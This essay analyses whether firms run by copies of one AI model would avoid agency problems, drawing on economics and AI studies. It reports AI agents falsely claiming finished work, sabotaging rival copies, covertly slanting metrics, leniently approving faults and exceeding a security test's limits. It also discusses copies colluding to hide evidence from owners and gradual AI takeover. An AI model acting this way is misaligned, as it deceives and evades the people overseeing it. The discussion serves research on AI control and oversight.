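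A later version had a single lead agent that looked even more like a bad employee. According to Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, it slept at random, refused to plan more than a few narrow tasks and claimed to have finished when it had not. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs at once, and split them up. An instruction to create "many tasks" produced only a few, while a request for 20 to 100 made the agent much more ambitious. This doesn't show that the agent had been shirking, because a willing worker who had not known how much the boss wanted would also respond to a quota.

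Some of the behavior depended on the model. Lin found that Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, while GPT-5.2 kept working on long tasks. The difference suggests that these tendencies come from the model's disposition, which every copy in a team of Opus 4.5 agents would presumably share.

A team made up only of copies had a related problem at Anthropic. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work without a leader. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost almost $20,000. Each copy usually chose the next most obvious problem. This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to work on, but when the copies tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes.

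Carlini fixed this by changing the information each copy received. A new test compiled most of the files with an existing compiler and only a random selection with the new one, so each copy saw a different set of faulty files. The copies could then work in parallel again, with no change to their weights or goal.

Assigning roles to AI agents doesn't always improve their work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of up to 80 agents that spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some teams had assigned roles, some had a chief executive, and others had only an instruction to form teams. The games were bad in all three cases. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by hardly touching one another's files, which in a human firm might look like departments guarding their territory. Changing the hierarchy didn't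 improve the teamwork, but using a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, did. Its agents shared much more code and still got most of their changes accepted.

### Agreement that looks like loafing

People often do less in groups, which psychologists call social loafing. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) uses a similar term for AI models that give in to a wrong consensus. The study used simulated peers, not live copies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in, but GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of assistant tasks fell from 100% to 43% when two peers endorsed a wrong answer.

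"Loafing" is misleading for many of these cases. In one set of trials, the model's reasoning was valid 68% of the time, but only 23% of its final answers were correct. It had often done the work and then discarded the result, which saves no effort. The model behaved more like a yes-man than a shirker, although it had no career to protect. Peers from the model's own family caused a larger drop in accuracy than peers from a mix of families, so an organization of copies could be especially prone to this problem.

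Groups of agents also get less from each added member than human groups do. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) models a group's total output as *N*^*t*, where *N* is the number of members. For human groups, *t* was between 0.49 and 0.90, so eight people produced about 2.8 to 6.5 times as much as one. For language models debating a question, *t* was at most 0.13, so eight produced at most about 1.3 times as much as one. The agents' answers were highly correlated, and a second copy that repeats the first one's answer adds little, regardless of effort. The paper does not claim that the agents engaged in social loafing.

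### Lenient managers and reviewers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one Claude instance managed another. A Claude shopkeeper called Claudius ran a small office shop and lost money, partly because it gave customers unwise discounts. Anthropic then added a chief executive, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model and was supposed to impose discipline.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash, the shop's chief executive, approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one gave up all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic suspected that the shop became profitable despite Cash.

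Anthropic traces many of the problems to training that makes models eager to help. Cash, the manager, shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both had the same disposition. Neither model had anything to gain from the customers, though the owner of a human-run shop might suspect that the two were colluding, or that Cash was meeting a target for discounts by moving the losses elsewhere. One of the most useful changes was a rule that Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the project, so the manager's effect is hard to isolate.

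A Claude reviewer at Anthropic made a similar error while testing applications that another Claude instance had built. It found real faults, convinced itself they did not matter and approved the work. Several rounds of changes to its instructions made it stricter, though its incentives stayed the same. Lead agents can also be lax. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgment that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

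Part of the leniency may come from familiarity. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when they believe they took it themselves. The effect is strongest for actions they have just generated, and the paper concludes that models recognize their own answers in some way. If so, a second copy of the same model might recognize them too.

But copies don't always excuse each other's behavior. When Vaid used a copy of Luna to review submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although other copies of Luna readily cheated. The reviewer had a definite rule to apply, while Cash had to judge how generous a shop should be. Cheating still spread despite the rejections, as 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat went on to cheat too.

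### Copies with incompatible orders

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* also describes an experiment that put copies of one model in real conflict. Three copies had instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging the others' work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a rival's. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

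Incompatible instructions caused this conflict, as they did for the shop copy with the freight limit. The conflict often ended when the copies realized that the others were following different orders. In many of the truces, they then removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide. People with a personal stake in the outcome would have had less reason to stop.

Some copies kept promoting their own side while they cooperated. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies agreed to a contest between their assigned programming languages. The copy assigned to Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Milgrom and Roberts would have called this an influence activity.

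Anthropic also describes agents that competed to get their own jobs through a shared system with limited capacity. They sent it automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Like the shop copies that kept their crates, the agents each pursued their own results and all did worse for it.

### Telling the causes apart

Studies that classify failures across many systems trace most of them to poor instructions and poor communication. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes work by Cemri and colleagues, who attributed about 42% of failures to specification problems, such as unclear roles, and about 37% to breakdowns between agents, such as missing context. The rest came from faulty checking or stopping at the wrong time. *ToMAS* (2026), which draws on the same classification, reports that it is based on 1,642 records from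 seven systems and that weak underlying models caused fewer of the failures.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) describes agents that never ask a necessary question, or act before combining what they know. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents also agree too early and ignore each other's corrections. These studies suggest that the failures come from a lack of skill or information, but a classification with no category for private interests would not detect such interests. It would count an agent that hid a fact for its own benefit as a case of missing context.

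In one experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as which candidate to hire, and divided the decisive facts among them. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%, although one agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The weaker groups probably failed through limited ability rather than conflicting interests, since the agents had no stake in the choice and the most capable model did far better. An outside observer could easily mistake such failures for agents hiding information.

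A variation on Vaid's design could separate the three causes. Suppose that, under the instructions, an agent earns one point for passing the faulty test, but its team loses three points each time an agent cheats. In half of the teams, each agent tries to maximize its own points, and in the other half, the team's total. Copies that follow private interests should cheat only when maximizing their own points. Copies with a habit of making tests pass should cheat in both kinds of team, and so should copies that mistake the faulty test for a real requirement, but the latter should stop after reading a note about the fault.

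However, a few lines of instructions may not give a model a real interest in its points. In Malenfant's game, Fable 5 understood its payoffs but often acted against them. A stronger experiment would train one set of copies on individual scores and another on team scores, then give both sets the same test.

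## Would the owners' problem with the copies remain?

Copies trained on a team score may stop competing with one another and still pursue a different goal from the owner's. Suppose a thousand copies run a chain of shops, and all aim to maximize its recorded sales. They will send stock to one another's branches and report their stock truthfully to head office. But if selling coats below cost raises recorded sales, they will do that too, and no copy will have a reason to object.

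A shared goal ends conflict among the copies, but it leaves open whether the owner shares the goal.

| What the copies want | Conflict among copies | Conflict with the owner | Can one copy check another for disloyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best rating for their own branch | Yes | Yes | To some extent, since rivals may gain by exposing each other |
| The highest recorded sales for the chain | No | Yes | No |
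| The highest profit for the owner | No | No | The owner doesn't need it |

The copies avoid a good deal of shirking and lobbying by moving from the first row to the second, but the move can still leave the owner worse off because she loses her informants.

### Checks that depend on different interests

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how organizations survive when the people who make the decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results and handing out rewards. The same person usually proposes a decision and carries it out. Fama and Jensen argued that organizations protect absent owners by having someone else approve it and measure the results. Auditors follow the same principle when they recommend that the person who sends bills should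 not receive or record the payments.

Splitting the work between two people deters fraud because the second person has interests of their own. A buyer who takes bribes from a coat supplier has to share them with whoever approves the orders, and that person might prefer to report the buyer. If both are copies with the same goal, the second can catch the first's mistakes but has no separate interest that would lead it to report the first.

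Other checks that Fama and Jensen describe also depend on people having separate careers to protect, which copies in one organization don't have. Colleagues learn a lot about one another's work, and competition for pay and promotion gives them a reason to use what they learn. Outside directors mostly hold senior jobs in other organizations, and their reputations there suffer if a company's controls fail while they sit on its board.

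Differences in conscience among employees also protect owners. Suppose a fraud requires the silence of 20 employees, each with a 10% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 12%. If the 20 are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%, even though each copy is as likely to report the fraud as each employee.

Real copies of a model don't always act alike, even with the same weights. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. Because the runs were separate, they don't show whether a well-behaved copy would have reported one that misbehaved.

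### Rival advocates

Courts and companies also get information by giving people opposite stakes. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why this can be cheaper than paying one impartial investigator. Suppose head office may raise the price of its umbrella, lower it or leave it alone. Looking for a good reason to raise it takes $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, as does looking for a good reason to lower it. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the price should stay the same. Head office can't see anyone searching, so it can base pay only on its final decision.

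Head office could pay a single analyst a bonus whenever the price changes. One search leads to a change 40% of the time, but two searches do so only 48% of the time, because the second result often cancels the first. The bonus therefore has to be at least $12,500 to make the second search worth the effort, and head office pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work. It could instead pay one advocate a bonus if the price rises and another a bonus if it falls. Each wins 24% of the time, so a bonus of about $4,170 is enough, and head office pays them a combined $2,000 on average.

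A copy that shared the owner's goal would carry out both searches without a bonus. If the copies shared some other goal, the owner could still tell one to argue for a higher price for the umbrella and another for a lower one. Both might argue hard, as the copy assigned to Rust did about programming languages, but leave out any fact that could harm their shared goal.

### When the supervisor sides with the worker

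Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) had already studied what happens when a supervisor and a worker cooperate against the owner. In a simplified version, the harbor branch may be in an easy location or a hard one, and only its manager knows which. If the location is easy but the owner believes it is hard, she sets a low target. This gives the manager an easier year, worth $10,000 to him, and costs her $10,000. She hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that the location is easy. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it.

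The manager would pay up to $10,000 to keep the proof hidden. Secret payments lose some of their value because they may have to take the form of favors or gifts. Suppose the supervisor would value this bribe at only $6,000. The owner can then prevent the bribe by paying slightly more than $6,000 for proof. Each discovery saves her about $4,000, compared with $10,000 if the supervisor were incorruptible. An investigator would find no corruption because nobody pays a bribe, but the threat of bribery still costs the owner about $6,000 per discovery.

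Suppose the manager and the supervisor are copies that both want spare computing power for a project the owner hasn't approved. The low target leaves them $10,000 to spend on it. The supervisor hides the proof without a bribe, so no value is lost in paying one, and neither copy has to trust the other to keep a bargain. If the supervisor could spend a reward on the same project, the owner would have to offer more than $10,000 for the proof, and supervision would save her nothing. If the supervisor had no use for a reward, no amount would persuade it to hand over the proof.

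The owner could use a supervisor with different interests, such as a person or a model from another developer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that developers might design AI agents that don't shirk, but that people may find such agents harder to control because their goals and reasoning are opaque. AI agents may also be better than people at monitoring other AI agents, which can act very fast and might cheat in ways people cannot detect. The owner may therefore have to choose between a supervisor that understands the work and one she can trust.

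Using a different model doesn't rule out collusion either. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments and market data in which independent pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without a common goal or an explicit agreement.

### What outside shareholders can see

The knowledge gap between owners and managers could also grow. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel expects the conflict between them to worsen because AI managers would suddenly know everything about the company, while its shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now.

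Fama and Jensen expect the same people to propose and approve decisions in organizations where one or a few people hold the relevant knowledge. These are mostly small firms, usually protected by the fact that the people in charge also own the business. Patel's company would be enormous, but a central AI would hold most of its knowledge. By the same reasoning, it would be efficient to let that AI propose, approve and check decisions. But the AI would not own the company, so the shareholders would lack the usual protection.

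The market gives shareholders some protection by correcting internal planning, an idea Patel takes from the writer Gwern Branwen. Profits and losses give slower feedback than internal plans, but they measure success independently of what the planners believe. If the chain sells coats below cost, it will run out of money even if a thousand copies agree that sales are all that matters.

Profit protects the owner less if the copies also keep the accounts, so she would need an outsider to compare the books with the bank's records. She would also learn little from profit about whether copies that serve her well now intend to stop later. Shareholders usually judge a company against its competitors, and Fama and Jensen add that a poorly run company risks a takeover by outsiders. If one organization controlled the whole economy, as Dai imagined, it would have no competitors to be compared with and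 no outsiders to take it over.

### Are smarter agents worse for their principals?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as high reported profits or few complaints, some systems come to seek influence, and people gradually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that this scenario amounts to predicting enormous agency losses, and that he knew of nothing in the economic literature to support it.

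Hanson finds it plausible that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose a chain run by people could produce $1 million a year but loses $100,000 to agency problems. If copies could produce $10 million and lost the same share, the owner's income would rise from $900,000 to $9 million. She would be worse off than with human staff only if the copies wasted or kept more than 91% of the output.

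Hanson also points out that economic models of agency usually assume agents who reason perfectly, yet find only modest losses. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse, on average, with more capable advisers.

But Hanson's own list of conditions that make agency problems worse includes agents who can coordinate easily, as copies with a shared goal can. It also includes agents who are hard to replace. A single copy is very easy to replace, but if the problem is in the weights, the owner has to replace all the copies at once with a different model.

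Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson argued in 2020 that existing models of agency can't settle the question. Most of these models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. This leaves out a central worry about very capable AI, that it will find a harmful action nobody had thought of. Carlier and Davidson searched the literature and consulted specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The models also tend to assume that courts will enforce contracts, and changing their assumptions can reverse their results.

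When Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano what he had meant, he said he didn't expect AI systems to take an unusually large share of the value of each task. They would make ordinary gains from delegated work, and the greater harm would come from what they later did with those gains. For example, a shop manager might save his bonuses for ten years, buy the building and evict the shop. Someone who studied only his contract would miss the eviction.

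Hanson answered that critics can object to the assumptions of any theory, and that people in ordinary agency relationships are often unaware of what their agents might do. He thought those who expect AI to be radically different should have to argue for that view. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the most extreme scenarios involve far more unawareness than ordinary human cases, and counted this against those scenarios. But they thought such unawareness would follow fairly naturally if AI suddenly became much more intelligent than people.

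Hanson's proportional rule is reasonable if the copies can take only a share of what they produce, but it doesn't cover copies that could also take the shops. Carlier and Davidson suggest that competition between AI agents might limit their gains, since AI is easy to copy. But copies with a shared goal would have no reason to undercut one another, so the competition would have to come from other models.

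### What outsiders know about current models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that depends on context from pervasive misalignment. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that there is severe pervasive misalignment it hasn't noticed. But if there were, it rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, compared with "likely" for the context-dependent kind. We would expect this difference if checks work best when only some of the copies are disloyal. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but that would do little to reassure someone who suspected every copy.

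In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk could rise as the models improve, even if their goals stay the same.

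The review also shows how much an outside auditor depends on the company. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators more access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check much of the evidence.

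Training may not give the copies any consistent goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. A copy that is loyal when it runs a shop might therefore behave differently when it negotiates a merger. This weakens the case that the copies would be loyal, but it also makes them less likely to all unite behind some other goal.

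Lindsey also worries that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less effective way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### If the copies want what the owner wants

In the favorable case, the copies share the owner's goal and both conflicts disappear. The owner can let them set prices and choose suppliers, and needs audits only to find mistakes. Some evidence supports this hope. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned", though he was still very worried about future ones.

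Researchers have also made progress on particular faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced these problems significantly and outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. They also worked on a benchmark not used in development, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But public tests already existed for these problems, and an owner also has to worry about faults that nobody has learned to measure.

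Loyal copies save the owner the cost of supervision only if she knows they are loyal. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they have some other goal, which would cost her $10 million. Checks that would prevent this loss are worth up to $500,000 to her, even though they would probably find nothing.

Like Shulman's employer, she can spread this cost over all the copies and test them when they have no memory of earlier trials. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen on using such gaps in an AI system's memory to check whether it is aligned. Lindsey's team is developing ways to monitor a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, which may reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

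The copies also have to be loyal to someone in particular. In the company Dai imagined, every worker tries to do what the chief executive wants. A human chief executive who wants to cheat the shareholders usually needs help from accountants and lawyers, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. Copies loyal only to the chief executive wouldn't refuse or tell anyone, so the shareholders could be in more danger than with human staff.

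## How much efficiency is at stake?

If the copies share the owner's goal, ending conflict inside the firm might be worth 5% to 25% of its revenue. The range is wide because nobody has measured most of the savings, so their sizes are assumptions.

This estimate compares a human firm with one whose staff have the same abilities but care only about the firm's success, so it leaves out what copies gain from skill and speed. Suppose the human firm is a service firm, such as an engineering office, with yearly revenue of $100 million, a payroll of $60 million and a profit of $10 million.

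### What loyal staff would save

Official job counts are a poor guide to what supervision costs. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* describes a Washington Post analysis of US census data showing that the number of frontline supervisors has fallen since about 2000. The number fell partly because employers now call many of these workers managers, often without changing their pay or duties.

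The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev count police, soldiers, private guards and workplace supervisors as "guard labor". A critic at Econlib, an economics website, points out that supervisors are the largest group in this count. The economic historian Douglass North thought supervisors add value because they help make property rights work. The same foreman can therefore be classed as a guard or a producer, and treating all management as policing would greatly exaggerate agency costs.

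We can instead make a rough estimate from the structure of the firm. Everyone except the chief executive has a boss, so if each boss has seven subordinates, about one person in seven is a boss. If bosses earn 50% more than other staff, they receive 20% of the payroll, or $12 million. Even loyal staff would need bosses to assign work, train people and solve problems. If bosses spend between 10% and 40% of their time keeping people honest, that costs $1.2 million to $4.8 million.

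The firm may also pay people extra to compensate them for bearing risk or to make them afraid of losing their jobs. This extra pay is assumed to add between 0.5% and 5% to the payroll. The rest of a bonus is ordinary pay in another form, which a loyal employee would still expect.

The best-known figure for fraud comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). It covers 2,402 completed investigations in 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000 and total losses of more than $3.4 billion. The examiners also estimated, based on professional opinion, that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. ACFE multiplies that 5% by the value of world output in 2024 to get more than $5.5 trillion, about 1,600 times the losses in its cases. This mixes two measures, since revenue counts a product each time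 one firm sells it to another, while world output counts it once.

The high case uses the examiners' 5%. The low case uses 0.25%, roughly the share of revenue that restaurants lost to theft their software could detect.

Lost effort may be the largest item. Piece rates led the same Safelite installer to fit about 22% more windows, but Safelite was an unusually favorable case. We assume that loyalty would have the same effect on one worker in ten in the low case and one in two in the high case.

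The last item is bad decisions caused by lobbying, flattery and slanted reports. No study estimates what these cost a typical firm, so the figures of 1% and 5% of revenue are guesses.

| Source of savings | Low assumption | Low case ($ million) | High assumption | High case ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision for honesty | 10% of bosses' pay | 1.2 | 40% of bosses' pay | 4.8 |
| Extra pay for risk and discipline | 0.5% of payroll | 0.3 | 5% of payroll | 3.0 |
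| Fraud | 0.25% of revenue | 0.3 | 5% of revenue | 5.0 |
| Lost effort | 22% more from one worker in ten | 2.2 | 22% more from one worker in two | 11.0 |
| Slanted decisions | 1% of revenue | 1.0 | 5% of revenue | 5.0 |
| Double counting | None | 0 | See below | −3.8 |
| **Total** | | **5.0** | | **25.0** |

The high case counts some losses twice, so it needs a correction. A buyer who takes a kickback commits fraud and also makes a bad purchase. ACFE found corruption in 45% of its cases, so the correction subtracts 45% of the $5 million for fraud. It also subtracts half of the extra pay, assuming that the workers who receive that pay don't hold back effort.

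Even after that, $25 million is close to the maximum. A firm that spends heavily on supervision should have less shirking, so few firms would have the high figure in every row. Also, up to $6.5 million of it would be a transfer to the owner from thieves and well-paid employees rather than extra output.

The total assumes that the copies are loyal to the owner, and it leaves out the cost of making them loyal and checking that they are. Disloyal copies with a shared goal would all be working together, and in ACFE's fraud cases the median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more worked together.

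### How losses grow with size

The table does not account for firm size. In a large organization, orders pass through many people, and each may change them a little. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the accumulated loss of control limits the size of firms.

In Williamson's model, each subordinate carries out a fraction *α* of what the superior intends, so with *k* layers below the top, *α*^*k* reaches the bottom. With six layers, 53% arrives if each layer passes on 90% (0.9^6), and 74% arrives if each passes on 95%. Halving the loss at each layer therefore raises effective output by about 38%, even though each layer passes on only about 6% more than before.

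The result depends heavily on the starting rate.

| Loss at each layer | Arrives after six layers | Arrives if each loss is halved | Gain in effective output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 94% | 6% |
| 5% | 74% | 86% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 74% | 38% |
| 25% | 18% | 45% | 152% |

These rates are assumed rather than measured. The economist Gordon Tullock used a 25% loss at each layer in his book *Economic Hierarchies* (1992). *Long Review*, an essay on the book, describes his example of a ruler with 39 subordinates in three layers, who can each perform ten acts a day. The 27 people at the bottom perform 270 acts, of which about 114 are what the ruler wanted. The ruler alone could perform only ten, so a hierarchy can be worth having even when it wastes most of its members' work.

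A loss of 25% at each level is probably too high for real firms. Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, noted that no American company then had more than ten levels or a million employees. Ten levels means nine steps from top to bottom, and losing 25% at each step would leave less than 8% of what the chief executive intended. A company that wasteful would need enormous advantages of scale to survive. Large firms may still be very inefficient. In *Preston McAfee on big firms*, Kling quotes McAfee, an economist, as saying he was most shocked by "how inefficient large firms can be", though McAfee's experience doesn't provide a rate of loss either.

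It is also unclear how much of the loss comes from conflicting interests. Williamson thought some of it would remain even if subordinates had exactly the same objectives as their superiors, because messages change as people pass them on. He cited an experiment by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which 18 people copied a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's version. The last drawing was recognizably a cat, though none of the copyists had anything to gain from the change. AI copies could avoid much of this distortion by forwarding the original message, but this improvement in communication would not depend on a shared goal.

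Halving the loss is therefore a strong assumption. If conflicting interests cause only a quarter of a 10% loss at each layer, removing them raises effective output by 18% over six layers. If they cause only a tenth, the gain is 7%.

Williamson's model estimates much of the same gain as the first table, so adding the two would count it twice. They can be compared by the improvement each requires per layer. Over six layers, a total gain of 25% requires an improvement of about 3.8% at each layer, and a gain of 5% requires only 0.8%. The 38% figure therefore implies more conflict than even the high case.

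Williamson's model also supports Dai's expectation that organizations of copies would grow much larger. A firm in the model adds layers until the extra output no longer covers the extra wages. This happens roughly when the share of orders that gets through falls to a certain level. If the loss at each layer halves, the firm can have about twice as many layers before reaching that level.

Suppose that every boss has seven subordinates and that six layers are best when each layer loses 10%. Williamson's formulas then imply that about 13 layers are best when each loses 5%, which would increase the bottom layer from 118,000 workers to 97 billion. The model holds the price fixed no matter how much the firm sells, whereas a real firm would run out of customers long before reaching that size, so the figure is not a forecast. But it shows that a modest improvement in control could remove control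 loss as a limit on size, leaving demand, knowledge and the law as the remaining limits.

A shared goal may not be the only way to keep control loss from limiting a firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz showed in 1978 that control loss from added layers of management sets such a limit only if employees know when someone is checking their work. An employer could therefore avoid the limit with unpredictable checks, which AI makes cheaper.

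### Human firms can use AI too

So far the comparison has been with a human firm that has no AI, but such firms are becoming rare. An OECD survey asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad, covering scheduling software and tools that don't use AI. Workers report less monitoring, with 37% of American workers saying in a 2024 survey that their employers monitored their productivity (Equitable Growth, 2026).

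AI has made some kinds of checking very cheap. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures and promised bonuses for the best ones. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. Having three graduate students grade the same captions cost $6,480 in total and took each of them an average of 54 hours.

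But people who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote more, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, in less time. They were also nearly twice as likely to paste in text from elsewhere. Their captions were worse than others of the same length, whether humans or an AI graded them. Cheap monitoring therefore has the same weakness as the till in the shop, because people put their effort into what they expect to be checked.

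Studies of ordinary electronic monitoring have found little benefit. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports on a 2022 analysis that combined studies of more than 23,000 people and found no correlation between monitoring and performance, though monitoring tended to increase stress. A 2020 study found that electronically monitored truck drivers broke the limits on driving hours less often but crashed more often.

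How an employer explains monitoring may matter more than the monitoring itself. Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, randomly assigned surveillance to workers in an online labor market. Surveillance had no significant effect on performance on average, but output fell when the employer introduced or removed it without linking the decision to how well the person had worked.

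AI managers can also save the owner money without making anyone more productive, by moving income from workers to the firm. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, studied 382 people doing repeated tasks. An AI manager gave lower ratings than human managers and cut wages by 40%, yet the workers' motivation and sense of fairness did not suffer.

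Better tools and more practice may bring larger gains. In ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, only 29% of organizations automated routine fraud investigation. If AI eventually let human firms remove a third of their agency costs, the advantage of loyal copies would shrink from 25% to about 17% of revenue in the high case, and from 5% to about 3% in the low case. The evidence on monitoring so far does not show that human firms have achieved a reduction close to that size.

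A firm that uses copies for most of its work and keeps some people would be a stronger rival. If people did a fifth of the work and caused losses at the same rate as before, those losses would be 5% of revenue in the high case and 1% in the low case. They might be somewhat larger, because the remaining people would probably hold senior positions. In ACFE's cases, the median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000, compared with about $50,000 for one by an ordinary employee. But keeping people also has a benefit, because they could report a disloyal copy. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

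Small firms could also be rivals. *The Headless Firm* (2026) accepts that AI helps large firms control their staff, but argues that AI also makes services cheaper to buy from outside. In fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law and medicine, a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over hundreds of customers. The paper predicts that large firms will grow in stable fields such as logistics and break up in fields that change quickly. The prediction is theoretical, but it identifies a disadvantage of size that loyalty would not remove.

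### Would the gain be decisive?

Copying offers much larger gains than loyalty does. If a person works 40 hours a week, a copy with the same skill and speed could work all 168 and produce 4.2 times as much, even if it were as self-interested as the person. The caption experiment suggests an even larger difference in cost for some tasks, since grading with ChatGPT cost less than a five-hundredth of what the students cost. Hadfield and Koh add that a firm can copy an improvement in one AI agent to all the others, which favors large firms whether or not the agents share a goal.

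AI tools also raise people's productivity by about as much as the estimate attributes to loyalty. *The Headless Firm* cites a study in which they raised workers' productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reports gains ranging from modest to more than 50% on particular tasks, though these had yet to appear clearly in economy-wide figures.

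An advantage of 5% can still matter a great deal in a market where customers buy from the cheapest supplier. The human firm earns $10 million on revenue of $100 million. If a rival staffed by loyal copies cut its prices by 10% and the human firm had to match them, its profit would disappear. The rival would still earn the $5 million it gains from loyalty in the low case.

Profits also let a firm grow. Suppose each firm has $100 million of capital, reinvests all its profit and keeps earning the same rate of return. The human firm grows by 10% a year, while the firm with loyal staff grows by 15% in the low case and 35% in the high case. After two years, the firm with loyal staff is 9% larger than the human firm in the low case and 51% larger in the high case. After ten years, it is 56% larger in the low case and nearly eight times as large in the high case.

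Such a lead would take years to become overwhelming, and rivals could use the time to get their own loyal copies. If a developer sells access to the same model to everyone, no customer keeps the advantage for long. A developer could keep its best model for itself, but then much of its lead would come from the model's skill rather than its loyalty. Loyalty alone would be decisive only if one organization could make copies share its goal, its rivals could not learn how for many years, and the true gain was near the top of the range.
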